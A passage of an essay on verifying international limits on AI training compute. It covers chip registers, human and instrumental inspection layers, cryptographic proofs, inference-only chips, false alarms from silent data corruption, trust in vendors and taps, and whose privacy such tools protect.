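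A register of chips would have to be almost complete to enforce a compute limit. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 32 hidden H100s could reach their draft cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, and about 3,200 could reach 10<sup>26</sup>. If the world had ten million such chips, 3,200 would be 0.03% of them. In the most optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has drafted a plan for a pause by the United States and China, 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. That would be 10,000 of the ten million chips, enough to perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, or 300 times the draft cap.

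The same hidden stock would be much less useful for overtaking today's best models. Fithian says that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The same training run would take between three and five years with 10,000 similar chips. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. If a register misses one chip in a thousand, the breakdown point is far above the cap in the draft treaty.

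### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The sensors would help inspectors estimate how much computing a site did and compare it with the declared work. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

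The scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement because they are less robust evidence. The site where OpenAI trained Astra is larger than Central Park, so it is easy to see from above, but a few thousand chips in an existing factory would be much harder to spot.

People are more likely than instruments to reveal a hidden site, because somebody has to buy the chips, install them and write the training code. A whistleblower programme would let staff report a narrow set of violations confidentially. Baker and colleagues consider this relatively simple and ready to implement, but can't say how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission,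 although third parties would find it hard to check their accusations.

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses. The benefit of combining them depends heavily on how independent they are. If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret programme, the chance of it going undetected would be 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12%. But taps and power meters can't expose a site before somebody finds it. If only the three human layers applied, the chance would rise to about 34%. It would be higher still if the government staffed the site with a small, loyal team, because that would weaken all three layers at once.

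The layers will also be ready at different times. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified with the equipment, but they expect states to be able to get around it until much more research is done. The human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, so an early agreement would rely most on them, even though their effectiveness is the least certain.

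AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes relying far more on human inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier AI companies and could read their messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would see about as much as a company's head of security does. They could probably enforce rules that are hard to write as a computation, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But this access would give up most of the secrecy that the cryptographic proposals are designed to preserve. A state could also still keep a separate team at a site where no inspectors work.

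### Proving that a known data centre did not train

A laboratory could also hide training in a declared data centre by claiming that the machines only answer customers' questions. Daniel Reuter and colleagues address this in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They want a data centre to be able to show that it did no frontier training, and to do so without revealing confidential information or interrupting its service to customers.

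Their method relies on a property they call compartmentalization. A workload has this property if the traffic in and out of the machines divides into input-output pairs that stay within set limits on the size of the input, the size of the output, and the compute needed to produce the output from the input.

In outline, the check could work like this:

1. The prover commits to a frozen copy of the model's weights and the code that runs it.
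2. Taps hash the traffic, and the prover divides the traffic into input-output pairs.
3. The verifier chooses some pairs at random.
4. A separate machine receives the frozen files and one of the chosen inputs, and has to reproduce the output within the compute allowance.
5. The verifier compares the hashes of the result with those from the taps, so it never sees the question, the answer or the weights.

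Answering questions passes this test easily, because each answer depends only on the frozen model and the conversation so far. A million tokens of text take up only about 2 megabytes.

Reproducing a training run on the separate machine is impractical because each step builds on all the earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory trained a model on a trillion tokens, which is a small run by current standards. To reproduce the final weights from the frozen files, the machine would need about 2 terabytes of text. That is a million times as much text as the largest ordinary question requires, and about three million times as much compute would be needed.

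The laboratory might try to disguise the run as a series of small jobs, one for each training step. But each job would need the latest weights and the running averages that guide the updates, and the frozen files contain neither. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the weights and averages would take up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the question. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their protocols during a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade them.

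A lower compute limit reduces the margin. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens uses about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state is 128 gigabytes, still 64,000 times the size of the question.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. Generating attempts at a task is inference, so it would pass the test. A laboratory could generate the attempts in its declared data centre and use them to update the weights at a small hidden site. In the earlier example, with eight attempts for each one used in training, nearly three-quarters of the operations would take place in the declared data centre. The laboratory would also have to replace the frozen model periodically, and the verifier would need evidence of where the new weights came from.

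*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers checks that a data centre is running only inference. Its author would be confident that such checks substantially slow training only if they accounted for more than 95% of the computation, wiped memory every few minutes, or reran outputs strictly enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. The author knew of no prototype that did any of these.

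Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a simpler method that needs no reruns. Operators would divide a data centre into pods, each just large enough to run one of today's biggest models. Each pod's link to the outside would be limited to one gigabit per second, and a router would send customers' requests to pods at random, so that the pods couldn't easily pass training data to one another. The company estimates that, under this setup, training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. The estimate comes from an analysis by an AI model, and nobody has built the system or tried to defeat it.

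Even if the estimate is right, the pods would do little to enforce a low compute limit. At the training speed that Lucid Computing assumes, a single pod could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 40 days without sending anything over its link.

### Chips that can't train

Another way to reduce the need for proofs is to change what the chips can do. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed the switch mentioned earlier, from making chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips. They call this a "hardwired pause", which would last about ten years. The new chips would restrict the operations needed for training.

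Inspectors would then watch a few factories instead of checking enormous numbers of calculations. Three of the researchers stress in Mint that few companies can supply these factories. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it depends on a single German company for mirrors. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

At least one such chip already exists. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the start-up Taalas has built a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into it. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, but nobody has published independent tests. The chip can run only that model, although it has some memory for small add-ons trained elsewhere.

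MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* accepts that chips of this kind are possible in theory, but objects that they are extremely restrictive, need a special manufacturing process and would have to keep up with changing model designs. The researchers behind the hardwired pause partly answer this by arguing that a chip built for one model would stay useful for much longer if nobody could train new frontier models. This assumes that the pause is already working, so buyers of the first generation of chips would have to rely on a promise that it will.

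The larger problem is the existing chips that can train models. Mint warns that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough enough census of these chips. Until the chips wear out or their owners give them up, verifiers would still need to show that they aren't being used for training, and Fithian admits that the tools for this are still being developed. Inference-only chips could therefore replace much of the cryptography in the long run, but not in the first years of an agreement, when the incentive to use the old chips would be strongest.

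### When an honest run fails

Even with a complete list of machines, inspectors couldn't explain every failed check. Chips sometimes produce a wrong number without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this happens once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a training run of ten million GPU-hours would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors, even if the laboratory had followed every rule. The researchers leave 13 problems open, including how to distinguish these errors from cheating.

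Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and each error falls in a different one. Between 0.1% and 1% of the steps would then fail an exact recheck. An error spoils only the step in which it occurs, because the next step starts from the recorded weights, whether they are right or wrong. If *e* is the fraction of spoiled steps and the verifier rechecks *k* steps in full, the chance that an honest laboratory fails at least once is

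1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Steps rechecked | Chance of a false alarm with 100 errors | Chance of a false alarm with 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 49 | 5% | 39% |
| 459 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

If a treaty treated every mismatch as a violation, inspectors checking the 1,000-step sample discussed earlier would accuse most honest laboratories. A laboratory that saved storage by keeping a copy of the weights only every 100 steps would be even more likely to face a false accusation. To recheck one step, it would have to replay the steps since the last copy, and a single old error among them would throw off the result. If the errors fell at random, between 10% and 63% of the 100-step segments would contain at least one.

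The parties could instead set a permitted number of mismatches. With 1,000 rechecks, even the higher error rate should produce about ten mismatches. A laboratory that trained on 10% more data than it declared, and left the extra steps in the record, would produce about 90. If the treaty allowed 40, the chance of accusing an honest laboratory or clearing the dishonest one would be less than one in a million.

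This allowance would be dangerous if it covered the trick described earlier, in which a laboratory secretly trains a copy of the model and swaps in the new weights at a single step. The swap would produce only one mismatch, which the laboratory could blame on a faulty chip. The allowance should therefore apply only to randomly chosen steps, and any unusually large change in the weights should be enough to prompt an investigation.

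### Investigating an alarm

Cankaya worries that a cheater could dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, and that a verifier could treat every malfunction as cheating. He compares the verifier's mistake to the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. He wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of technical error or malice.

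The first stage could be almost private. The laboratory would repeat the failed step on several other machines and prove the results. If the results matched the record, the first recheck was wrong and the investigation would end. If they matched one another but not the record, either the original chip had failed or somebody had altered the record. The laboratory would then disclose which chip had done the work, so that inspectors could test it. A defective chip would probably make more errors under test, but a cosmic ray would leave no trace in the chip. In that case the parties might examine the neighbouring steps in the guarded room that Cankaya proposes, and as a last resort inspectors might question the staff.

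A guilty laboratory would have a strong reason to stop cooperating before the last stage. Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice in nuclear non-proliferation, where others can presume that a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. The treaty could also make refusal itself a violation.

Every stage reveals some information. A fault that the verifier deliberately causes in the guarded room leaks only one bit, as explained earlier, but an investigation can expose much more. If a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B spread its 15.6 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, investigating ten alarms by opening the data for one step each would expose about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the dataset. But a single investigation that exposed the weights would reveal the whole model.

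A hostile verifier could therefore cause false alarms to obtain access, and a cautious prover might resist a genuine investigation for the same reason.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year arose from a similar problem. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some tremors would need an on-site inspection. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

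An AI agreement would need a similar number for investigations of unexplained mismatches. Better instruments could reduce the uncertainty, but the August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that they can also make the agreement worse for the prover. Harmless-looking compliance reports might, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and power use, they might show how quickly a country could put its chips to military use. Patterns of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are, so even an honest explanation for an alarm would be useful to a rival. The verifier could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

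The essay proposes a requirement it calls filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. According to the essay, nobody knows whether monitoring of frontier compute could meet this requirement against a determined state.

Supporters of random checks reply that a verifier can deter cheating without resolving every doubt. A state that wants to stay in the agreement, the covert adversary described earlier, can't afford to be caught even once. In 1963, however, random inspections would have been a limited deterrent. If 100 ambiguous tremors a year had included one secret test, three randomly chosen inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7% chance. By the earlier formula, with three inspections, the loss from getting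 caught would have had to be more than 32 times the gain from cheating to deter the test. With seven, it would have had to be more than 13 times the gain.

The argument fits compute limits better, because an underground test is a single event, whereas a large training run takes months and usually leaves thousands of entries or messages to check. The verifier can also check most of them without sending anyone into the building. A high chance of detection therefore seems achievable with few intrusions when the machines are declared. The chance for hidden machines depends mostly on chip counts and human sources, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

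Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. The leader makes no progress during the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the rival could catch up by secretly resuming development. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. After 18.9 months, it takes less than 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

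The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs and on compute doubling every six months, so they aren't forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the secrets it exposes, which would add to its burden. The time inspectors take to investigate a mismatch also matters. If they took three months to establish whether a faulty chip or cheating had caused it, and it was cheating, the other country would have lost nearly half of that 6.89-month window before it began to respond.

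## Whether trust is removed or moved

A compute limit enforced with cryptography still needs accurate chip counts, working taps and fair investigators. One objection is therefore that cryptography only moves trust rather than removing it. Instead of relying on the prover's word, as under self-reporting, a verifier using a zero-knowledge proof relies on a program, a proof system, devices in the prover's building and the people who maintain them. If any of these fails, a false claim can still pass.

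### An old objection

Nick Szabo, who belonged to the cypherpunks' circle, made an early version of this objection in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001). He argued that designers who assume a trusted third party leave a security hole that somebody has to fix by other means. He recommended replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". In these terms, a government that trusts a network tap is vulnerable to the tap and to anyone who can tamper with it.

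Szabo's main example was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The software that encrypted web traffic cost each user a few dollars, but Verisign, the leading authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate. The authorities' identity checks were also much more vulnerable to attack than the encryption. He concluded that designers should estimate what the third parties will cost before choosing the mathematics. Verifying compute limits may involve a similar imbalance, because the estimate of $15,000–25,000 for proving a compute claim excludes the cost of the people who would guard the taps, count the chips and investigate alarms.

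The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same case against blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind bitcoin, in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019). He argued that they shift some trust from people and institutions to cryptography, software, computers and networks, rather than eliminating the need for it as enthusiasts claimed. Any of these technologies may be a single point of failure. Banks can reverse a mistaken payment, but someone whose bitcoin wallet is hacked has no recourse. He also noted that power drifts back to a few companies. Anyone can help run bitcoin, but one firm makes most of the specialised hardware.

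A compute limit is harder to secure than a ledger in that somebody has to vouch that the record of a training run matches what the chips did. Neha Narula (2025) points out in *The limits of cryptographic privacy* that a proof about a blockchain's contents needs no outside authority, because the blockchain's own record determines what is true.

### Five methods compared

The table lists what a verifier is vulnerable to under five methods of checking a compute limit. All five methods also need a complete count of chips and somebody to settle disputes.

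| Method | Who must be honest | What must be free of flaws | Who can check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | The laboratory | The laboratory's own records | Its staff, and outsiders only through leaks or an audit | A false total passes, though a court may punish the laboratory later |
| Human inspection | The inspectors | Their access and judgement | Each government can question its inspectors and send others | Inspectors miss a violation, or learn secrets that nobody can take back |
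| Attestation by chips | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The chip, its firmware and its secret key | Almost nobody outside the manufacturer | Anyone with the key can sign false reports, and one design flaw affects every chip of that type |
| Sampled recomputation | Whoever builds and guards the shared cluster | The cluster, the hash function and the device that recorded the hashes | Both sides can inspect the cluster and repeat a check | A false record passes, or the weights and data leak |
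| Zero-knowledge proof with a network tap | Whoever looks after the tap and its key | The proof checker, its special circuits, the proof system and the tap | Any expert can examine the public software, but only people on site can examine the tap | A false record passes, and its proof looks like any other |

Self-reporting requires trusting the fewest things, but one of them is the developer, which has the strongest motive to lie. A method that requires trusting more things can therefore be safer, depending on what they are.

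Attestation does badly because so few people can check the chips. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. A state could take dozens of chips apart and still not know whether the rest were the same. It could ask to watch the chips being made, but this might reveal the trade secrets of Nvidia and TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, and their governments would probably object.

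Sampled recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs differ most in the consequences of a failure. If the shared cluster leaks, a rival may obtain the model's weights. If the proof system is unsound, a laboratory can pass off false claims as true, but the flaw doesn't by itself reveal anyone's weights.

### What a valid proof still relies on

Suppose a laboratory declares a maximum of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and answers every challenge with a valid proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the verifier then has to trust only the public proof checker, the specifications of the special circuits and the soundness of the zkVM's proof system. That is a fair account of the software, but the conclusion that the laboratory stayed within the limit also depends on several other things.

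The same checking software works for every model, so one thorough audit protects everyone, but a flaw could let any laboratory cheat. The special circuits must match how each type of GPU rounds numbers, and nobody has established how many test calculations are needed to confirm a match. The proof system also relies on assumptions about hash functions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues decline to claim the usual error rate of 2<sup>−128</sup> for a complete working system.

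The verifier also has to protect its own secrets, including the audit seed and the key it uses to sign the finished record. If the laboratory stole the signing key, it could rewrite the record after learning which steps the verifier had chosen.

In the formal version of the design, the tap mixes a secret key into each hash of the traffic, because a verifier could use plain hashes to test its guesses about what the laboratory was doing. The tap and the prover hold this key, but the verifier must not learn it. This is awkward because the verifier is supposed to own the tap, which would contain a secret the verifier isn't allowed to read and sit in a building the prover controls.

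A valid hash also doesn't show who made it, because anyone with the key can compute one for invented traffic. If the prover holds the key, the verifier needs some other way to tell that a hash came from the tap, such as a signature made with a second key that the prover never sees. Simmons's seismometers similarly let the host read their messages but not forge them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the key is kept safe. Their security theorem doesn't cover a compromised tap, collusion between the tap and the prover, confusion when keys change, or flaws introduced by the manufacturer. They suggest keeping the key in a trusted execution environment but acknowledge that this would require trusting the environment's manufacturer and its attestation. This would move trust from the tap's custodian to a chip company, not remove the need for it.

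Finally, the verifier relies on whoever counted the chips and on whoever decides whether a failed check was an accident.

The theorem itself shows how much these omissions matter. It bounds the chance ε that a false record passes by a sum:

ε ≤ ε<sub>commitments</sub> + ε<sub>entries</sub> + ε<sub>steps</sub> + ε<sub>proofs</sub> + ε<sub>seed</sub> + ε<sub>other</sub>.

The terms cover the cases where the prover opens a commitment to different data, the checks miss the false entries within a step, the sample misses every false step, a false proof passes, or the procedure fails to keep the seed secret and fixed. The last term covers the sampling formula and the verifier's signature. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000, the largest term is ε<sub>steps</sub>, at about 4.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

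Let *p* be the chance that somebody has compromised the tap and can make a false record pass. The bound becomes *p* + ε. If *p* is 1%, the tap accounts for more than 99% of the bound, and making ε a thousand times smaller would barely change it. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*, and a state determined to cheat would try to raise it. After a certain point, money spent on guards and spare taps would therefore help the verifier more than money spent on better proofs.

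### When moving trust is an improvement

Szabo thinks some holes are worse than others. He calls it a big win when a designer can replace a complicated third party with simpler ones plus mathematics. A device that only hashes network traffic is much simpler than an AI company with thousands of employees, and its job is narrow enough to test. He also distinguishes blind trust from well-informed trust, such as trusting armour that has stopped bullets in many tests.

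One way to judge a change is to count how many parties must collude to pass a false claim and how many it takes to leak a secret. Suppose three independent institutes check a training run, and each has a 5% chance of secretly working for the laboratory. If all three must approve the run, the chance of a corrupt approval falls from 5% with one institute to 0.0125%. But if each must see the data and has a 5% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 14%.

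Szabo describes a similar tradeoff in Chaum's mixes, chains of relays that hide who is writing to whom. One honest relay is enough to protect the sender's privacy, but the message is lost if any relay fails.

Zero-knowledge proofs largely avoid this tradeoff because the people who check them never see the data. A hundred institutes in different countries could check the same 200-kilobyte proof without increasing the risk to the model's weights. This is the best argument that cryptography does more than move trust around. Rerunning a calculation in a guarded room lacks this advantage because every additional set of computers handles the secrets.

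It also matters whether a cheater has to corrupt one device or many. Harack and colleagues observe that random inspections can deter a state that must alter a wide range of hardware, but not one that needs to alter only one chip. Suppose a laboratory has one tap on each of its 12,500 servers and uses a tenth of the servers for a secret run. It has to corrupt about 1,250 taps to hide the traffic. If inspectors can recognise a corrupted tap, examining 44 taps at random gives them a 99% chance of finding at least one. That protection disappears if all the taps share a hidden flaw that lets the laboratory control them without leaving a trace. The parties should therefore buy the taps from several suppliers, ideally in countries with opposed interests.

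Openness is only useful if both sides can confirm that a device matches its published design. This seems possible for simple chips. Harack and colleagues report that engineers can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than those in modern GPUs. But they expect inspectable chips to be slower, and a tap between training servers would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a tap with a mathematically verified design and packaging that reveals tampering, but nobody has shown that such a device can be both fast enough for the job and simple enough to inspect. If it can't, the tap will have some of the same weaknesses as the chips it was meant to replace.

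It also matters whether anyone would notice a failure. People would notice if a tap stopped sending hashes, but they might not notice if it sent false ones. Similarly, a proof that exploits an error in the checker looks exactly like a valid one. Human inspection has an advantage here, because a bribed inspector may confess or leave a trail of payments.

Schneier's point about recourse suggests that the parties should also plan for failures they discover late. If researchers found an error in the checker after two years, the laboratory could prove the old steps again with a corrected version, provided it still had the data or could replay the training from saved copies. Nobody could repeat the check under the arrangement that needs less storage, in which the laboratory deletes each window's data after the check. A treaty that requires laboratories to keep enough for an exact replay would preserve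 some recourse without making them store every copy of the weights.

Between rival states, a proof combined with taps that both sides can examine would do much better on these tests than self-reporting. The gain is smaller between a laboratory and its own regulator. Schneier recommends asking what a system would look like without the new technology. Without the proof, a national regulator would still have inspectors, courts and fines, and it may do well enough with attestation and occasional visits.

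Szabo advises designers to leave a small security hole open if attacks through it aren't a serious threat, instead of creating a new third party to guard it. Under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for example, verifiers wouldn't need to trust a chip company just to monitor the traffic inside a single rack.

### Experts and vendors

Few ministers or diplomats could judge whether a proof checker was sound. Schneier asks whether people would rather trust a legal system or computer code they lack the expertise to audit. Most officials presented with a zero-knowledge proof would have to take a cryptographer's word that the laboratory had complied.

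An official doesn't have to understand the proof if experts with opposed loyalties reach the same conclusion about it. Arms control has always depended on specialists, and the politicians who negotiated over nuclear tests couldn't read seismograms either. Each government needs to be able to choose its own experts, and those experts need to be able to check the same evidence. American and Chinese cryptographers could each study the public checker, compile it on their own machines and run it on the same proof. If they disagreed, they could look for the line of code responsible, whereas two inspectors who disagree about what they saw in a building have no such method.

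This answer works for the United States and China, but less well for countries with few cryptographers, which would have to believe one of the larger powers or hire advisers from abroad. The opinion of these countries matters because an accusation of cheating carries more weight if other countries accept it. An international team of experts could help, but these countries would then have to trust the team.

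Dependence on vendors is harder to escape. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues criticise verification by special-purpose chips partly because an international agreement can't rest on a single firm's supply chain. Their own design reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Their reference zkVM comes from RISC Zero, though another zkVM could replace it. The taps have to interpret messages that Nvidia's communication software sends between servers, and Nvidia can change the format of those messages.

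Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the changing format. Nvidia could support a special mode with a documented format, the verifiers could maintain their own modified version of the software, or they could insert a separate program that gives the tap a standard copy of each message. Relying on Nvidia would take the least work, but it would give the company influence over whether the treaty functioned. The verifier would also need a way to confirm which connection carries which messages, because software on the prover's own machines assigns messages to connections.

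Companies may not want to reduce their role. Szabo warned that firms are tempted to become the third party on which everyone depends, and that auditors and lawyers favour systems that need their services. Verisign's success showed how lucrative that position could be. A treaty could limit this temptation by requiring public specifications and at least two independent suppliers for every component. That would be hard to achieve for GPUs while Nvidia dominates the market.

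### Evidence from rival states

There is little evidence that rival states accept each other's cryptographic assurances when much is at stake. The closest precedent is the monitoring network for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, which operates even though the treaty isn't in force. Stations in the United States, Russia and China send signed data to a shared centre in Vienna. This shows that rivals can agree on how to sign data from sensors on one another's territory. However, governments can check the readings against their own seismometers, so they don't have to rely on the signatures alone. India, Pakistan and North Korea also announced their nuclear tests after 1996, so nobody needed a signature to prove that those tests had happened.

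Other precedents are weaker. Neither the zero-knowledge comparison of warheads nor the signed missile count appears to have become part of a treaty. Schneier mentions companies that refused to trust a supply-chain blockchain run by IBM and the shipping company Maersk because it wasn't their own. States will probably be more cautious about AI than these commercial rivals were about shipping records.

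States have reason to be suspicious of companies that sell cryptographic equipment. In 2020, journalists revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The Soviet Union and China had never been among its customers. A vendor from a neutral country would therefore not be enough to reassure a suspicious state.

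Governments have been more willing to adopt foreign methods that anyone can examine. In 2001 the United States chose a cipher designed by two Belgian cryptographers as its national standard, after a public competition in which experts from many countries tried to break the candidates. But Belgium is an ally, and the cipher was a published algorithm rather than a device in a rival's data centre. China has its own standards, including a hash function called SM3.

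Two rival states might not have to agree on one hash function. Harack and colleagues suggest using several in parallel, which would let each state contribute one that it trusts. If a laboratory committed to every record with both SM3 and the American SHA-256, it could replace a record undetected only by defeating both at once. A weakness in either function might reveal something about the laboratory's data, but this extra risk seems acceptable if each record includes a long random number.

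States that agreed on an algorithm would still be far from agreeing on a tap. A trial would provide more convincing evidence. Each state would install its equipment around a cluster training a public model, and the other state's engineers would try to forge a record without being caught. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and they could hold the trial before signing a treaty.

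## Whose privacy the tools protect

Even if rival states learned to rely on each other's taps and proofs, these tools would mostly protect the secrets of companies and governments, whereas the cypherpunks wanted cryptography to protect individuals. Whether governance and privacy can coexist therefore depends partly on whose privacy is at issue.

### Personal privacy, trade secrets and military secrets

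Personal privacy is a person's control over what others learn about her. A company's trade secrets are the models, data and methods it keeps from competitors. A state's military secrets include where its chips are and what its armed forces do with them. Baker and colleagues call a check confidential if it protects models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft, which fits trade secrets best.

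| Method | Personal privacy | Trade secrets | Military secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Inspectors may come across customers' data | Inspectors may see code, data and methods | Inspectors learn where the chips are and may learn their purpose |
| Audit of cloud bills | Records who rented how much, but not what they computed | Reveals how much compute a company rents | Reveals any military use of the clouds it covers |
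| Rerunning samples in a guarded room | Sampled data enter the room, but nobody has to read them | Weights and data are only as safe as the room | A leak of even a few bits could matter |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Hides personal data from the verifier, but not from the laboratory | Hides weights, data and most of the design | Hides the model, but not the site |
| Adding up totals by secure multiparty computation | Needs no personal data | Hides each total, except for what the result gives away | Hides each state's total in the same way |
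| Limits on data links | Nobody has to store or read customers' data | Needs no access to code | Inspectors have to enter the site |

A laboratory could train a model on stolen medical records and still give a valid proof that it stayed within the compute limit. The proof would hide the records from the verifier, but the laboratory would already have violated the patients' privacy.

No method in the table can hide a military data centre from a verifier who needs a complete count of chips. A state could seek a treaty exemption for the site, but that would leave a gap in the count.

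### The case for coexistence

Hughes distinguished private matters, which a person doesn't want the whole world to know, from secret ones, which she doesn't want anybody to know. A zero-knowledge proof fits his idea of privacy as selective disclosure, because a laboratory can show that it complies while keeping its methods private. An inspection is more like the payment systems Hughes criticized, which identify the payer even if she doesn't want them to.

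Hughes had voluntary disclosure by individuals in mind, so compulsory proofs by companies need another justification. The essay *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* offers one by counting governments and corporations as machines and claiming that "Machines do not have privacy rights." They may have legitimate secrets, such as intellectual property, but the essay treats refusing a check as a confession if the check demonstrably keeps those secrets. One of its examples is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after secretly spending billions of dollars of customers' deposits. An exchange can use a Merkle tree to let each customer confirm that its reported total of customer balances includes hers, without revealing anyone else's. The rival exchange Kraken adopted this method, and FTX ignored it.

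This reasoning is currently too strict for compute limits. By the essay's own account, zero-knowledge proofs suit confidential data only if the data is small, can be interpreted by an algorithm, and has already been authenticated. A list of account balances comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The record of a frontier training run can fill petabytes, and its authenticity depends on a tap that nobody has built. A laboratory might refuse for honest reasons, such as slower training or fear that the tap would leak its weights. A refusal would look much more suspicious once tested equipment existed.

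The slogan "privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful" also supports checks on large laboratories. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) attributes a similar view to many cypherpunks, who wanted privacy for individuals and transparency for governments and corporate elites. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run is clearly among the powerful, but a zero-knowledge proof lets it conceal everything except the one fact being proved. The slogan supports that secrecy less well than it supports the checks themselves.

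A high limit would not affect ordinary users. Someone running a single H100 at 40% of full speed would need about 8,000 years to reach a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so nobody would need to monitor them or ask them to prove compliance.

Verification might give some users more freedom, because governments that can't check how people use chips may restrict who can buy them. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls on advanced chips cover more than a dozen countries and affect harmless uses as well as military ones. If the United States could verify what buyers did with the chips, it might be able to allow more sales.

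### Control without disclosure

Narula doubts that hiding data is enough, warning that "the information is hidden, but the control remains". She imagines people having to prove that they are creditworthy before they use a ride-sharing app, or healthy before they enter a building. People would find these requests more acceptable because each proof leaks no specific data, and services would make more of them because software made it easy. People might then go from constantly disclosing data to constantly proving things about themselves.

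If only a few large laboratories had to prove their compliance, everyone else could still run their jobs without permission. But once software can automatically prove that a job is below the limit, a cloud provider might demand the proof from every customer, including a student who rents eight chips for a weekend. She would then need permission to do her work, even though the proof would reveal nothing about it.

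Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argues that cryptography shifts power and can favour either side. He thinks ordinary encryption tends to help individuals, because it is cheap, easy to share and strong enough to keep out a government. But a film company can also use it to lock a film inside a device that its buyer can't open, and a government can demand a copy of the keys. Proofs of training lack the features that he thinks help individuals. Proving a single full training step might occupy 1,024 GPUs for hours, and the secrets the proof protects belong to whoever owns the GPUs.

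He also criticises differential privacy, a formal method of adding noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. In his view, the owner of the database is treated as trustworthy and those who query it as the threat, although people usually have more to fear from the owner. Ilya Mironov, an expert on the method, told him that an organisation could treat its own analysts as the threat, or that people could keep their data on their own machines. Rogaway replied that convenience and the authorities' desire to hold data would almost always lead to a central database. His criticism also applies to proofs of training, which protect the laboratory's secrets from the verifier but don't involve the people whose writing is in the dataset.

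In a 2014 interview that Rogaway quotes, Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the US military's research agency, imagined organisations collecting everyone's data in encrypted form and searching it for suspects with a court's approval. Rogaway dismissed the plan as nonsense because it was unclear who would hold which key. He worried that such talk helps officials make mass collection sound respectful of privacy.

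### Cloud customers

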